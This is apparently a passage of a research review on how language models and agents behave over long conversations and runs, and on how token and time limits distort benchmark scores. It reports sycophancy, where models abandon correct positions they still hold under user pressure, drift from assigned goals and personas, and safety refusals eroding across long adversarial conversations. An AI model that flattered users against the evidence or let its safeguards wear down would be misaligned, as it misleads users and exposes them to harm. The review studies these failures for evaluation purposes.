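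The models mostly hadn't lost track of the facts. Where Tang and colleagues could read a model's reasoning, the correct position was still there in 50% to 89% of collapses, depending on the model and the set of questions. (Claude Sonnet 5 was the judge as well as the user and one of the tested models, so its own result deserves some suspicion.)

The pressure in this test is close to cross-examination. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tried to stay nearer to everyday life, with conversations of five user messages and five replies about topics such as work, family and health. Eight current models failed in 26% to 64% of the 390 conversations that tested for sycophancy, and 94% of the failures that the judge cited came after the first reply. This timing is less striking than it looks, because 80% of failures would come after the first reply if they were spread evenly over all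 five, and the scenarios build up pressure by design.

An instruction at the start still had a strong effect throughout these conversations. A system prompt that put accuracy first cut Gemini 3.8 Flash's failure rate from 64% to 7%, but it also made the model ignore or misdescribe users' feelings more often. Pulipaka and colleagues also recognise that a model should change its mind when the user gives good evidence, and no model failed to do so in any of their runs.

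On medical questions, *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) similarly reports sycophancy in 7.0% of replies in multi-turn conversations and 2.5% of replies to single messages. Four of the five models had higher rates in multi-turn conversations, though these rates ranged from 0.4% for GPT-OSS-120B to 14% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B.

### Drift away from a role

Over a conversation, a model's manner can change as well as its opinions. Researchers call this persona drift, a gradual departure from the character its developer or user gave it.

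In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured how far three open models drifted from their usual assistant character during conversations. They recorded each model's activations, the numbers it computes as it writes, while it acted as the assistant and while it played up to 275 other roles. The difference between the average activations in these two conditions gives a direction, the Assistant Axis, and a reply's position along it indicates how assistant-like the model is. Simulated users held 100 conversations of up to 15 turns with each model in each of four areas. The models stayed close to the assistant end in coding and writing help. They drifted far from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, although these were no longer than the coding and writing conversations.

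The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the model's next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous reply. A model that seems to have drifted over ten turns may largely be responding to the tenth message, though that message depends on the nine before it. In a separate test, the further a model's first reply was from the assistant end, the more often the model gave a harmful answer to the next question, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52.

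As a dialogue goes on, models tend to drift from a character that a user has assigned. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), their responses became less faithful to the character and closer to those they give without one, especially when they also had a task to do. The dialogues were far shorter than the models' context windows, so the instruction to play the character was still in their context.

Models sometimes drift out of character even when coding. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models on transcripts of long coding sessions and found that some drifted substantially, mainly in their tone and how they described themselves. Some drifted almost at once, others after tens of agent steps, and one hardly at all. The sessions were much longer than Lu and colleagues' 15-turn conversations, and the two studies measured drift differently, which may explain why their results disagree. In most cases,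 the model was continuing a transcript that another model had produced, so the results don't show how far it would drift on its own.

### Refusals in long contexts

In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards are more reliable in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" in long ones. For example, it wrote that ChatGPT may correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages may give an answer that violates its safeguards. The statement gives no failure rates and doesn't establish whether the number of messages or their content causes the decline.

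Researchers can isolate the effect of length by filling the context with meaningless text. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) added up to 200,000 random tokens to harmful requests for AI agents. GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% of the requests without the added tokens and nearly 40% with 200,000 of them. Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate fell from about 80% to somewhere between 10% and 40% (the paper gives both figures). GPT-5 refused most requests at every length tested. Length alone can therefore make some models refuse more often and others less often.

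A change in refusals does not necessarily mean a change in safety. With 200,000 tokens of filler, Grok 4 Fast's score on harmless versions of the tasks fell to zero, so it probably could not have carried out the harmful ones it no longer refused. GPT-4.1-nano's score on the harmless tasks halved, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of its extra refusals.

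Random filler also lacks the person in OpenAI's example who keeps returning to the same subject. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) tested three open models against a simulated user who pursued one harmful request throughout each conversation, either for specialised medical advice or about weapons. A second copy of the tested model played the user, and a safety classifier, Llama Guard 4, labelled every reply safe or unsafe.

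Salmani and Lewis report conversation length as "depth". The opening request has depth 0 and the model's replies have odd depths, so depth 11 is the sixth reply and depth 101 is the 51st. The table shows the percentage of replies at each depth that the classifier labelled safe.

| Model | Request | 1st reply | 6th reply | 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | medical | 90 | 46 | 28 |
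| GPT-OSS-20B | weapons | 100 | 55 | 38 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | medical | 100 | 43 | 22 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | weapons | 100 | 61 | 44 |
| Gemma 4 26B | medical | 85 | 38 | 15 |
| Gemma 4 26B | weapons | 100 | 52 | 36 |

Most of the decline comes early. The average safe rate drops by 47 points over the first five further replies and by another 19 points over the next 45 replies.

This pattern can't arise just because longer conversations give a model more chances to reply unsafely, since the rates are for single replies, not whole conversations. The conversations also continued after an unsafe reply, so dropouts don't distort the later figures, unlike in the sycophancy test of Tang and colleagues.

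Salmani and Lewis don't attribute the decline to length alone, because the number of turns, the user's accumulated messages and the model's own earlier replies all grow together. In the second half of the long conversations, the classifier labelled more of the simulated user's messages safe than at the start, yet the model's replies kept getting worse. This suggests that the latest message can't explain the whole decline, and earlier concessions may well have made further ones more likely. But the researchers point out that a harmless-looking message can still serve the harmful aim. Making the same request after fifty exchanges of neutral talk would help separate these effects, but their experiment doesn't include that test.

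The study tested only two requests, too few to show how common such declines are. No people checked the classifier's labels, and a classifier that takes the rest of the conversation into account may be more likely to label late replies unsafe. Each model also played the user in its own conversations, so its figures depend partly on how persuasive it is in that role. The figures in the first column are less certain than they look, because the main experiment produced only 20 first replies for each model and request. Twenty safe replies out of 20 are compatible with a true rate as low as 86%, but the declines are much too large to be explained by this uncertainty.

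### When the user explains a harmless purpose

Sometimes a model ought to become more willing to help as a conversation goes on. In *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models with CarryOnBench, a set of 398 requests that look harmful but have an innocent purpose. For example, a marketing student asks how to imitate a celebrity on social media. The conversations had 4 to 12 turns, including two to six replies from the model.

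The researchers measured usefulness with a checklist of about 18 harmless pieces of information that the user needed, and credited the model for each one that appeared in any reply. A judge also rated the harmfulness of every reply from 1 to 5, and the conversation received the rating of its worst reply. Both scores can rise but not fall as replies are added, so it is essential to compare conversations in which the user explains the purpose with equally long ones in which the user only objects, rephrases the request or makes remarks such as "I see".

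Averaged over the 14 models, usefulness was 36 points higher for the whole conversation than for the first reply when the user explained the purpose, and 11 points higher when the user didn't. The harmfulness rating rose by about 1.5 with an explanation and 0.65 without. Explaining the purpose thus made the models much more useful, and their worst replies more harmful, than extra turns alone did.

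In all 14 models, the share of conversations with at least one reply rated harmful (4 or 5) was higher after explanations than at the first reply. The increase varied widely between models, with the share rising from 7.9% to 12.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 9.4% to 65.0% for Qwen3-Next-80B. Conversations that opened with a complete refusal ended with about the same harmfulness ratings as those that opened with a helpful answer.

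The type of message mattered even for single replies, where having more attempts could not explain the difference. After the user explained the purpose, the next reply was 16 points more useful than the model's average and 0.32 more harmful. When the user asked again with the purpose included in the question, the reply was 15 points more useful than average and 0.84 more harmful. When users challenged the model without explaining anything, the reply was 7 points less useful than average and no safer.

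Thirteen of the 14 models were more useful over the whole conversation than when they received the request and its purpose in one message. Zheng and colleagues conclude that accumulated context works better than an explanation at the start. However, the comparison favours the conversation, because it gave models two to six replies to cover the checklist instead of one.

Earlier messages can also be a good reason for more caution. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2026) describes training ChatGPT to notice when earlier signs of distress or harmful intent change the meaning of a request that would otherwise look ordinary. In tests with long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the underlying rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20%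 to 30% or from 60% to 90%. It did report an absolute figure for an earlier GPT-5 update, over 95% reliability in long, difficult conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*.

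## How behaviour changes during long agent runs

An agent can fill its own context without further input from the user. Suppose someone asks an agent to fix a bug in a program without changing how other programs use it. The agent opens a file, and the harness adds the file's contents to the context. The agent then edits a line, runs the tests, reads the error message and tries again. Each command and its result stay in the context for the next step.

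By step 200, the run could have gone wrong in several ways. The agent may have misread a file at step 12 and spoiled all its work since. Its failed edits are still in the context, and the model may make more like them. The user's condition about other programs is now a few words among tens of thousands. If the harness has compacted the context, the summary may have left that condition out.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

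If an agent must get every step right, and each step succeeds with probability p independently of the others, it completes n steps with probability p^n. The number of steps it can complete half the time is then

ln(0.5) / ln(p)

At p = 99% this is about 69 steps, and at 99.5% about 138, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the length. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that small gains in accuracy per step, which look like slowing progress on short tests, can mean large gains on long tasks.

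They then tested whether the error rate per step really stays constant. Their prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number from −99 to 99 to each of many common five-letter words. Each user message names one word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total and replies with the new total. The task needs no planning and no outside knowledge, and all but the two smallest of seven open models were nearly perfect on the first step. Even so, the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of a flawless record within 15 rounds of one message and one reply. (The models had to answer directly, without reasoning first.)

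A constant error rate of about 4.5% per round would be enough to produce that result, but the error rate rose as the rounds went by. Sinha and colleagues found this by scoring each round on whether the model had added the new number correctly to its own previous total, even if that total was wrong, so that an old mistake didn't count again.

The cause could be the growing context or the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with invented ones that contained a chosen share of wrong totals, then measured accuracy in the 100th round. With an error-free history, the smaller models were still less accurate than at the start, so length alone reduced their accuracy. Three models with over 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were almost perfect with the error-free history, but their accuracy fell as the share of errors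 rose. Since the length was the same throughout, the errors must have caused this drop. A model's own mistakes in its context make further mistakes more likely, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. They suggest that it happens because models are trained to produce likely continuations, and another error is a likely continuation of a history full of errors.

Qwen3 models that reason before they answer didn't show the effect, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to favour the right answer over a likely continuation. Another possible reason is that the context didn't contain their reasoning from earlier rounds, so they worked on each round afresh.

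Telling a model to recheck its previous total before each new addition helped Gemma 3 models at first but used up their context windows sooner. It hardly helped the Qwen3 reasoning models, which made arithmetic mistakes while rechecking. Keeping only the most recent rounds in the context worked better, but this is safe here only because the latest total contains everything the model needs from earlier rounds. An agent fixing a bug has no such total, so shortening its context can remove information it needs along with its old mistakes.

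Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in failed runs from three agent benchmarks. They estimate that something similar happened in about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). In one shopping run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. The estimates come from reading annotated failures, without comparison runs in which the earlier errors were corrected, so they show that the pattern is common but not that earlier errors caused the later ones.

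### Agents that repeat themselves

In January 2026, government AI institutes published a joint test of agents that included hacking tasks (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*). Two unnamed open models, Model E and Model F, both made ten attempts at each of 119 tasks. The testers labelled a run repetitive if the agent called the same tool with identical arguments in at least three consecutive turns. This happened in 28.9% of Model E's runs and 12.4% of Model F's.

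The models' reasoning differed much more. The testers found consecutive passages of reasoning that were more than 75% alike in wording in 55.3% of Model E's runs and 3.6% of Model F's. In one run, the agent announced that it was giving up because the system didn't respond to its tool calls, then repeated the announcement word for word.

Model F permanently abandoned about 40% of its failed runs, usually long before it ran out of tokens, compared with less than 10% for Model E. Its shorter runs gave it fewer chances to repeat itself, so the gap between 28.9% and 12.4% may overstate how much more prone to repetition Model E is at any given step.

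Repetition was much more common on tasks that the models usually failed. Agents may repeat themselves because they are already stuck, and some of the obstacles weren't caused by the agent. On the easier of the two benchmarks, a keyword search found signs of faults in the test machine, such as missing files or timeouts, in 40% of Model F's failed runs and 13% of Model E's.

Failed runs averaged 133 messages, compared with 28 for successful ones. An agent stops when it solves a task, but one that can't solve it may continue until it gives up or hits a limit. Run length therefore depends partly on how well the agent is doing, so a higher failure rate among long runs is not evidence that length causes failure unless the tester controlled the length.

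### Less consistent errors in longer runs

Suppose an agent repairs the same program ten times. If the same test fails every time, its error is consistent, and if a different test fails each time, the error varies from run to run. *The Hot Mess of AI*, a 2026 paper from Anthropic researchers, splits errors in this way. The systematic part is the squared bias and the varying part is the variance, and

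error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

For software repair, *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) calculates error-incoherence from a record of which tests each attempt passes. Error-incoherence rises as the model reasons for longer and takes more actions. Part of the evidence comes from sorting questions by average reasoning length, and harder questions could lead to longer reasoning. But the same trend appears among runs with the same task and reasoning budget, which differ in length only by natural variation. Difficulty can't explain that, although a run may still become long because it is going badly, as in the joint exercise.

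Error-incoherence is also a share of the total error, so it can rise while a model improves. With a squared bias of 0.3 and a variance of 0.1, error-incoherence is 25%. If the squared bias falls to 0.1 and the variance stays the same, error-incoherence doubles to 50%, although the total error has halved. A higher value therefore means that failures are harder to predict from one run to the next, not necessarily that they are more frequent.

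### When the original goal loses influence

An agent can also carry out every step competently while gradually departing from its assigned goal, which researchers call goal drift. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) tests for it with a simulated stock trader. The system prompt gives the agent a goal, and the environment later pushes it towards a competing one. The stocks are divided into two groups, one suited to the assigned goal and the other to the competing goal.

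The scoring covers drift through actions and drift through inaction. An agent drifts through actions when it buys stocks from the wrong group, or saves its money when its goal calls for investing. In some versions, the agent first pursues a temporary goal and must then return to its main one. It drifts through inaction if it fails to sell the stocks it bought for the temporary goal. The best agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with extra scaffolding, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but all the models drifted to some extent. Drift correlated with a growing tendency to continue patterns already in the context, which resembles self-conditioning.

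The agent can only fail to sell late in a run, because it has nothing to sell until it has finished the temporary phase. A shorter test would miss this fault even if the model's behaviour didn't get worse over time.

Other late faults may appear only because a longer run has more steps in which to fail, just as a longer conversation has more replies that can go wrong. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) accounts for this in episodes of up to 20 steps, which an agent can end at any point by making a "claim". For each step, it estimates the chance of a first claim among only the agents that have not yet made one.

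Business simulations test whether agents can stay on course for much longer. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson had models run a simulated vending machine, with stock to order, prices to set and a daily fee to pay, for over 20 million tokens per run. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs. But every model had some runs that fell apart, for example after it misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order, and the models rarely recovered. The failures showed no clear relation to the point at which the context window filled up, so lack of space is probably not the main cause. (These models date from early 2025 or before, and the results say little about how often current ones would fail.)

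Compaction makes it harder to tell why an agent has lost its goal. If the summary leaves out a condition the user set, the model can't follow that condition, however well it attends to its context. A fair test of compaction would run the same tasks with and without it, using tasks short enough to fit in the context window without compaction.

### METR's time horizon

Most agent tests record only whether the agent completed the task, and METR's time horizon comes from results of this kind. METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, usually by averaging the times of people who succeeded. METR then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the successes and failures:

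success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time, h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time-horizon measure, put o3's horizon at around 110 minutes and found that the horizons of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons now double about every 3.6 months, which raises yearly growth from about 3.3 times to about ten times. Public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

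The 27 hours are human working time. An agent's run is usually much shorter, partly because it takes fewer actions. METR explains that agents can often write a piece of code in one go where a person would build it up in stages. Run lengths can also vary widely for the same human working time, because an agent that is stuck may keep trying long after a successful one would have stopped.

The human times for long tasks are also uncertain. METR (2026) expanded its collection to 228 tasks in January, but had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that took eight hours or more. METR considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable on that collection. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error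 in the human times as large as the typical spread between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3.

### A constant failure rate

Why should an agent that can do a day's work not manage two days? In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human time that a task contains. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work then has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The success rate is

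0.5^(t/h)

so the 50% horizon h acts like the half-life of a radioactive substance. One way to get this result is for a long task to consist of many small ones, all of which the agent must get right.

METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. Under the model, its 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.322 times as long, or 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data.

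People's results fit the constant-failure-rate model much worse. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of 1.5 hours. Twelve hours is eight times as long, so the model predicts a success rate of 0.5^8, or about 0.4%, but the actual rate was above 20%. Ord's paper gives the 12-hour prediction as 6.25%, but that figure comes from halving the success rate each time the length doubles, when it should be squared. The gap between the model and the human data is therefore wider than the paper suggests.

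By February 2026, Ord had dropped the constant rate, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A reanalysis of METR's data had used a more flexible formula,

success rate = exp(−(t/s)^k)

where s is a time scale. The failure rate is constant if k = 1, falls during the task if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. According to Ord, the estimates of k were about 0.6 for most AI agents and 0.37 for people. (Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons of 15 and 59 minutes correspond to a k of about 0.83.)

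The choice of formula matters most at high reliability. Ord notes that the 99% horizon is a twentieth as long under the flexible formula as under METR's curve, though both fit the available data about equally well. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty.

A k below 1 can arise because some tasks are easier than others, even if agents don't become more reliable as a run goes on. It therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the experiments on self-conditioning. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of attempts at easy one-hour tasks and 10% of attempts at hard ones, with equal numbers of each, for an average of 50%. If the failure rate is constant within every task, the agent succeeds on 81% of easy two-hour tasks and 1% of hard ones. The average is then 41%, compared with 25% if every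 one-hour task had a 50% success rate. The overall curve flattens even though the failure rate doesn't fall during any run. Ord had pointed out this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper.

Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that whenever METR's curve has a β of 1 or less, exactly the same curve can come from a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates or from a mixture in which the failure rate rises within every task. Measuring the curve more precisely therefore wouldn't show which mixture produced it.

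Repeated attempts at the same task are more informative. In the example, two attempts at a one-hour task both succeed 41% of the time on average (half of 0.9² + 0.1²), the same as the success rate of a single attempt at a two-hour task. The two rates are equal for any mixture of constant failure rates. If two attempts both succeed more often than a single attempt at a task twice as long, the failure rate is rising within tasks. Zhao found this pattern for all five leading models in METR's older data set and for three of the five that could be tested in the same way in the newer one. But in the newer data, the pattern disappeared for all ten leading models when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times.

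### The same steps in a longer task

Both readings of METR's data assume that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested a version of this assumption on a chain of small calculations. The model gets a starting number and two lists. At each step it multiplies the current number by the next entry in one list and adds the next entry in the other. The 24-step version of each problem is the first half of the 48-step version, and Qwen3-8B attempted each of 100 problems eight times at each length.

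The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) when the task ended there, but in 573 of 800 (72%) when the task continued to step 48. A second experiment used new problems and the developer's recommended settings. Of the runs still correct after step 18, 1.8% went wrong by step 24 when the task ended there, compared with 13.4% when 24 more steps followed. A different model, gpt-oss-20b, did 31.5 percentage points worse on the first 48 steps when the task had 96 steps than when it had 48.

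For Qwen3-8B, most of the loss came from the longer lists in the prompt, although they added only 144 tokens. Asking for more steps with the lists unchanged made little difference. For gpt-oss-20b, the lists accounted for about half of the loss.

A long task can thus be harder from early on, before the model has made any mistakes that could mislead it. Testers can't distinguish this from a failure rate that rises during the run if they look only at results at the end of a task. Zhao suggests recording whether each run is still correct at fixed checkpoints, and comparing tasks that begin the same way.

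Qwen3-8B did much better on steps 25 to 48 when Zhao gave them to it as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate value. Its error rate returned to about the level of the first 24 steps of a short task. The new task had shorter lists and left out the model's earlier reasoning, so either change could be responsible. The model worked through each task in a single reply without tools, so it is unclear whether agents would benefit as much from a fresh start. Agents would also need a way to check the intermediate result, which is easy for a chain of sums but often hard for a half-finished program.

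## How token, turn and time limits shape scores

Most tests count a run that hits a limit as a failure, so the score depends partly on where the tester set that limit.

### Unfinished runs marked as failures

In extreme cases, a token limit determines almost the whole score. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026) gave several large models about 2,000 tokens per answer on problems from AIME, a maths competition for school students. Kimi K2 scored 0% and used 2,048 tokens on average, which is evidently the limit itself, so practically every answer was incomplete. GPT-5.4 Mini used 1,714 tokens on average and scored 36.7%. Kimi K2 scored 63.4% on an easier set of maths problems, where it needed only 1,342 tokens on average. The AIME scores therefore reflect how briefly the models write more than whether they can solve the problems.

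*Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) treats a run that reaches a fixed step limit as censored, meaning its outcome is unknown. Medical researchers do the same with patients who are still alive when a study ends. The tester must set the limit in advance so that it doesn't depend on how the run is going. Whether to count such a run as a failure depends on what the score is for. A customer who will pay for only 2,000 tokens gets no answer from Kimi K2, but a tester who wants to know what the model can do learns very little from a run cut off at that point.

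Token limits can also affect the models that judge solutions. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026), several judges vote on whether a solution's reasoning is sound, and a judge that runs out of tokens before reaching a verdict can't approve the solution. The solution may then fall short of a majority even though no judge rejected it.

An agent's time limit includes the time its tools take to run. *Timely Machine* (2026) points out that total time is therefore not proportional to the number of tokens. If an agent has 15 minutes and compiling a program takes 10 of them, it has 5 minutes left for everything else, however few tokens it has used.

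Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, measured how time limits affect scores on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. More than half of the failed runs were timeouts, and with some harnesses the share was about 68%. The scores of two harnesses running GPT 5.4 differed by 20 percentage points under the standard time limits, but the gap closed when both had more time. For GPT 5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. Most of the apparent difference in ability was therefore a difference in speed. Speed can matter in its own right, but the standard scores don't separate it from ability.

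Limits can also differ within a single comparison. *PAST-Bench* (2026) runs the same model in several agent programs, one with 1,200 seconds per episode and the others with 300. An episode that times out scores zero, and the testers don't repeat it.

### Scores as a curve

McFadyen and colleagues replace the single score with a curve over all budgets up to the limit. For each run i, they record its best mark s_i and the number of tokens κ_i it had used when it first reached that mark. The run's score at a budget of t tokens is

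S_i(t) = s_i if κ_i ≤ t, and 0 otherwise

and the curve is the mean over all N runs:

S(t) = (1/N) × Σ S_i(t)

On pass/fail tasks, the curve gives the share of runs that had submitted a correct answer by the time they had used t tokens.

Suppose five runs have a cap of 10 million tokens. Four of them first submit a correct answer after 0.4, 1.5, 3 and 7 million tokens, and the fifth never does. The curve rises from 0% to 20% at 0.4 million tokens, to 40% at 1.5 million, to 60% at 3 million and to 80% at 7 million, then stays flat up to the cap. Stopping the runs at 1 million tokens would have given a score of 20%, and stopping them at 5 million would have given 60%.

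To find out whether a test ended too early, McFadyen and colleagues calculate the slope at the cap:

slope = (S(cap) − S(cap/2)) / log10(2)

A doubling is about 0.301 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, so dividing by 0.301 gives the slope in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. In the example, the slope is (80 − 60)/0.301, or about 66 points. If the fourth run had succeeded at 4 million tokens instead of 7 million, the final score would still be 80%, but the slope would be zero. A steep slope suggests that a larger budget would have produced more successes, and a slope near zero indicates a plateau.

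McFadyen and colleagues call the remaining growth weak if the slope is below 1 point. This threshold is strict, because with 100 tasks and five runs of each, two runs that first succeed in the second half of the budget are enough to exceed it. FrontierMath, a test of expert-level mathematics, had only 12 tasks in this study, so one late success among 60 runs gives a slope of 5.5 points.

The curve can never fall, because each run is scored on its best answer, even if the model later replaces it with a worse one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks. The effect was strongest on HealthBench (medical advice), where models often found a good answer and then made it worse.

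### Gains beyond the usual budgets

The main experiment tested six models, three generations each of Claude Opus and GPT-5, on five benchmarks: FrontierMath, HealthBench, TerminalBench (version 2.0 of the command-line test above), SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields). The researchers also reused results from two of AISI's hacking tests, which brought the total to 12 models and the largest budget to 100 million tokens.

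A model could submit up to 999 answers in one run, with context compaction where needed. In the main experiment, each model made ten runs at every task, five with feedback and five without. With feedback, the harness reported whether each answer was correct (on HealthBench, the number of points) and ended the run at the first fully correct one. Without feedback, it confirmed only that it had saved the answer. To prevent endless repetition, the harness also ended a run once a judge found three consecutive answers equivalent.

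The table shows how much the average score rose between the largest budget in common use and the budget used in this study. The last column shows the gain per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
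| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that larger budgets would add little to scores on the two software benchmarks, but this seems doubtful for TerminalBench. The gain there is small mainly because the budget rose by little more than a third. Per tenfold increase, it is close to the gain on FrontierMath. All six models also had slopes above the threshold at the cap. The 7.3 million tokens correspond to a time limit of 3.3 hours, the longest for any task in the benchmark, while half the tasks allow 15 minutes or less. The gain is probably much larger when measured from the limits most tasks have, which would fit the many timeouts that Buchanan and colleagues found.

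The HealthBench result is more convincing, because a budget over 600 times the usual one barely raised scores. On FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, the gains varied between models by about as much as the average gains.

Scores can plateau for several reasons. On The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score probably levelled off because the model could get no further, whereas Claude Mythos Preview had already completed most of the attack. On a set of 71 shorter hacking tasks, none of the ten models' scores levelled off within 50 million tokens.

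Runs may also end long before the token cap. When models got no feedback, 92% of runs on SWE-Bench Pro and all runs on HealthBench ended because the model kept submitting the same answer. A larger token budget couldn't have helped these runs unless the harness had also got the model to try something new. On TerminalBench, 34.5% of the runs without feedback used the whole budget.

### More tokens or more answers

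Nearly all published evaluations that state how many answers a model may submit allow only one. Compared with those evaluations, McFadyen and colleagues therefore changed both the number of tokens and the number of answers. To measure the effect of the extra answers, they compared the share of runs that were correct at the first submission with the share that were correct at any submission.

Letting models try again raised scores by 6 points on FrontierMath, 10 on TerminalBench, 14 on SWE-Bench Pro and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. On SWE-Bench Pro, this helped far more than extending the token budget from 16 to 30 million. Nearly all of the gain came within three or four submissions, so most models must have achieved it well before they reached the usual budget.

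On Humanity's Last Exam, the benefit of extra answers built up over 12 or 13 submissions, and much of it came after the usual 64,000 tokens. The 17-point gain from extra answers therefore overlaps with the 12-point gain from extra tokens, so adding them would count some successes twice.

Feedback made a large difference on this benchmark. Extra submissions added 25 points when the model learned whether each answer was right, and 9 points when it didn't. On SWE-Bench Pro, they added 16 points with feedback and 13 without. On the other three benchmarks, feedback had no significant effect on whether a model eventually succeeded. Whether a test should give feedback depends on the use it is meant to represent. For example, a programmer can run a test suite after every attempt, but someone with an unanswered research question has no known answer to check against.

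HealthBench also shows a 14-point gain from extra submissions, but part of it may come from noise in the judge's scores, which differed from the consensus of two stronger judges with a standard deviation of about 0.24. For this analysis, a run passed if any answer scored at least 0.38, and the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. McFadyen and colleagues argue that the errors cancel out because they go in both directions, but that applies to averages. If the errors were independent and normally distributed, an answer that deserves 0.30 would pass 37% of the time, and at least one of three such answers would pass 75% of the time. The real errors were partly shared between answers to the same question, which makes the effect smaller.

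A tester can also split the same token budget across separate runs. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs that each had a tenth of the budget, counting the task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. At the largest budget, splitting raised the average score from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 63% to 65% on FrontierMath. Ten short runs began to outscore one long run at about 219,000 total tokens on Humanity's Last Exam and at 9 to 10 million on FrontierMath, where each attempt needs more tokens. The three newest models to attempt FrontierMath (GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6) did worse with ten short runs than with one long run.

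### Why a fixed limit can hide progress

A limit lowers a model's score only on tasks that the model could otherwise solve. Suppose an older model solves 40% of tasks within 1 million tokens and 42% within 10 million, while a newer one solves 50% and 65%. The newer model's lead grows from 10 points to 23 with the larger budget, so a test that stops at 1 million tokens misses more than half of that 23-point lead.

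On FrontierMath, which follows this pattern, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while most of the later ones kept improving up to larger budgets. Newer models solved more tasks on all six benchmarks in this part of the analysis. On FrontierMath, TerminalBench and the shorter hacking tasks, the extra tasks they solved were mainly hard ones. Newer models also gained more from each tenfold increase in tokens on these three benchmarks, once they had begun to succeed. The other three benchmarks showed little or no such trend.

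Tight limits can also exaggerate progress. On four of the six benchmarks, newer models needed fewer output tokens for the tasks they could solve. If two models can solve the same tasks but the newer one needs half as many tokens, it will look more capable under a small budget even though the two score equally under a large one. Which effect is stronger depends on the benchmark, so comparing generations requires testing a wide range of budgets.

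### When a larger budget doesn't help

The joint exercise by government AI institutes seems to show the opposite. Seah and colleagues gave Models E and F 2.5 million tokens per run on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking tasks. About 81% of Model E's failed runs hit the limit, but doubling it to 5 million tokens hardly changed the success rate, which was around 10%. Both models' success rates had levelled off before 1 million tokens.

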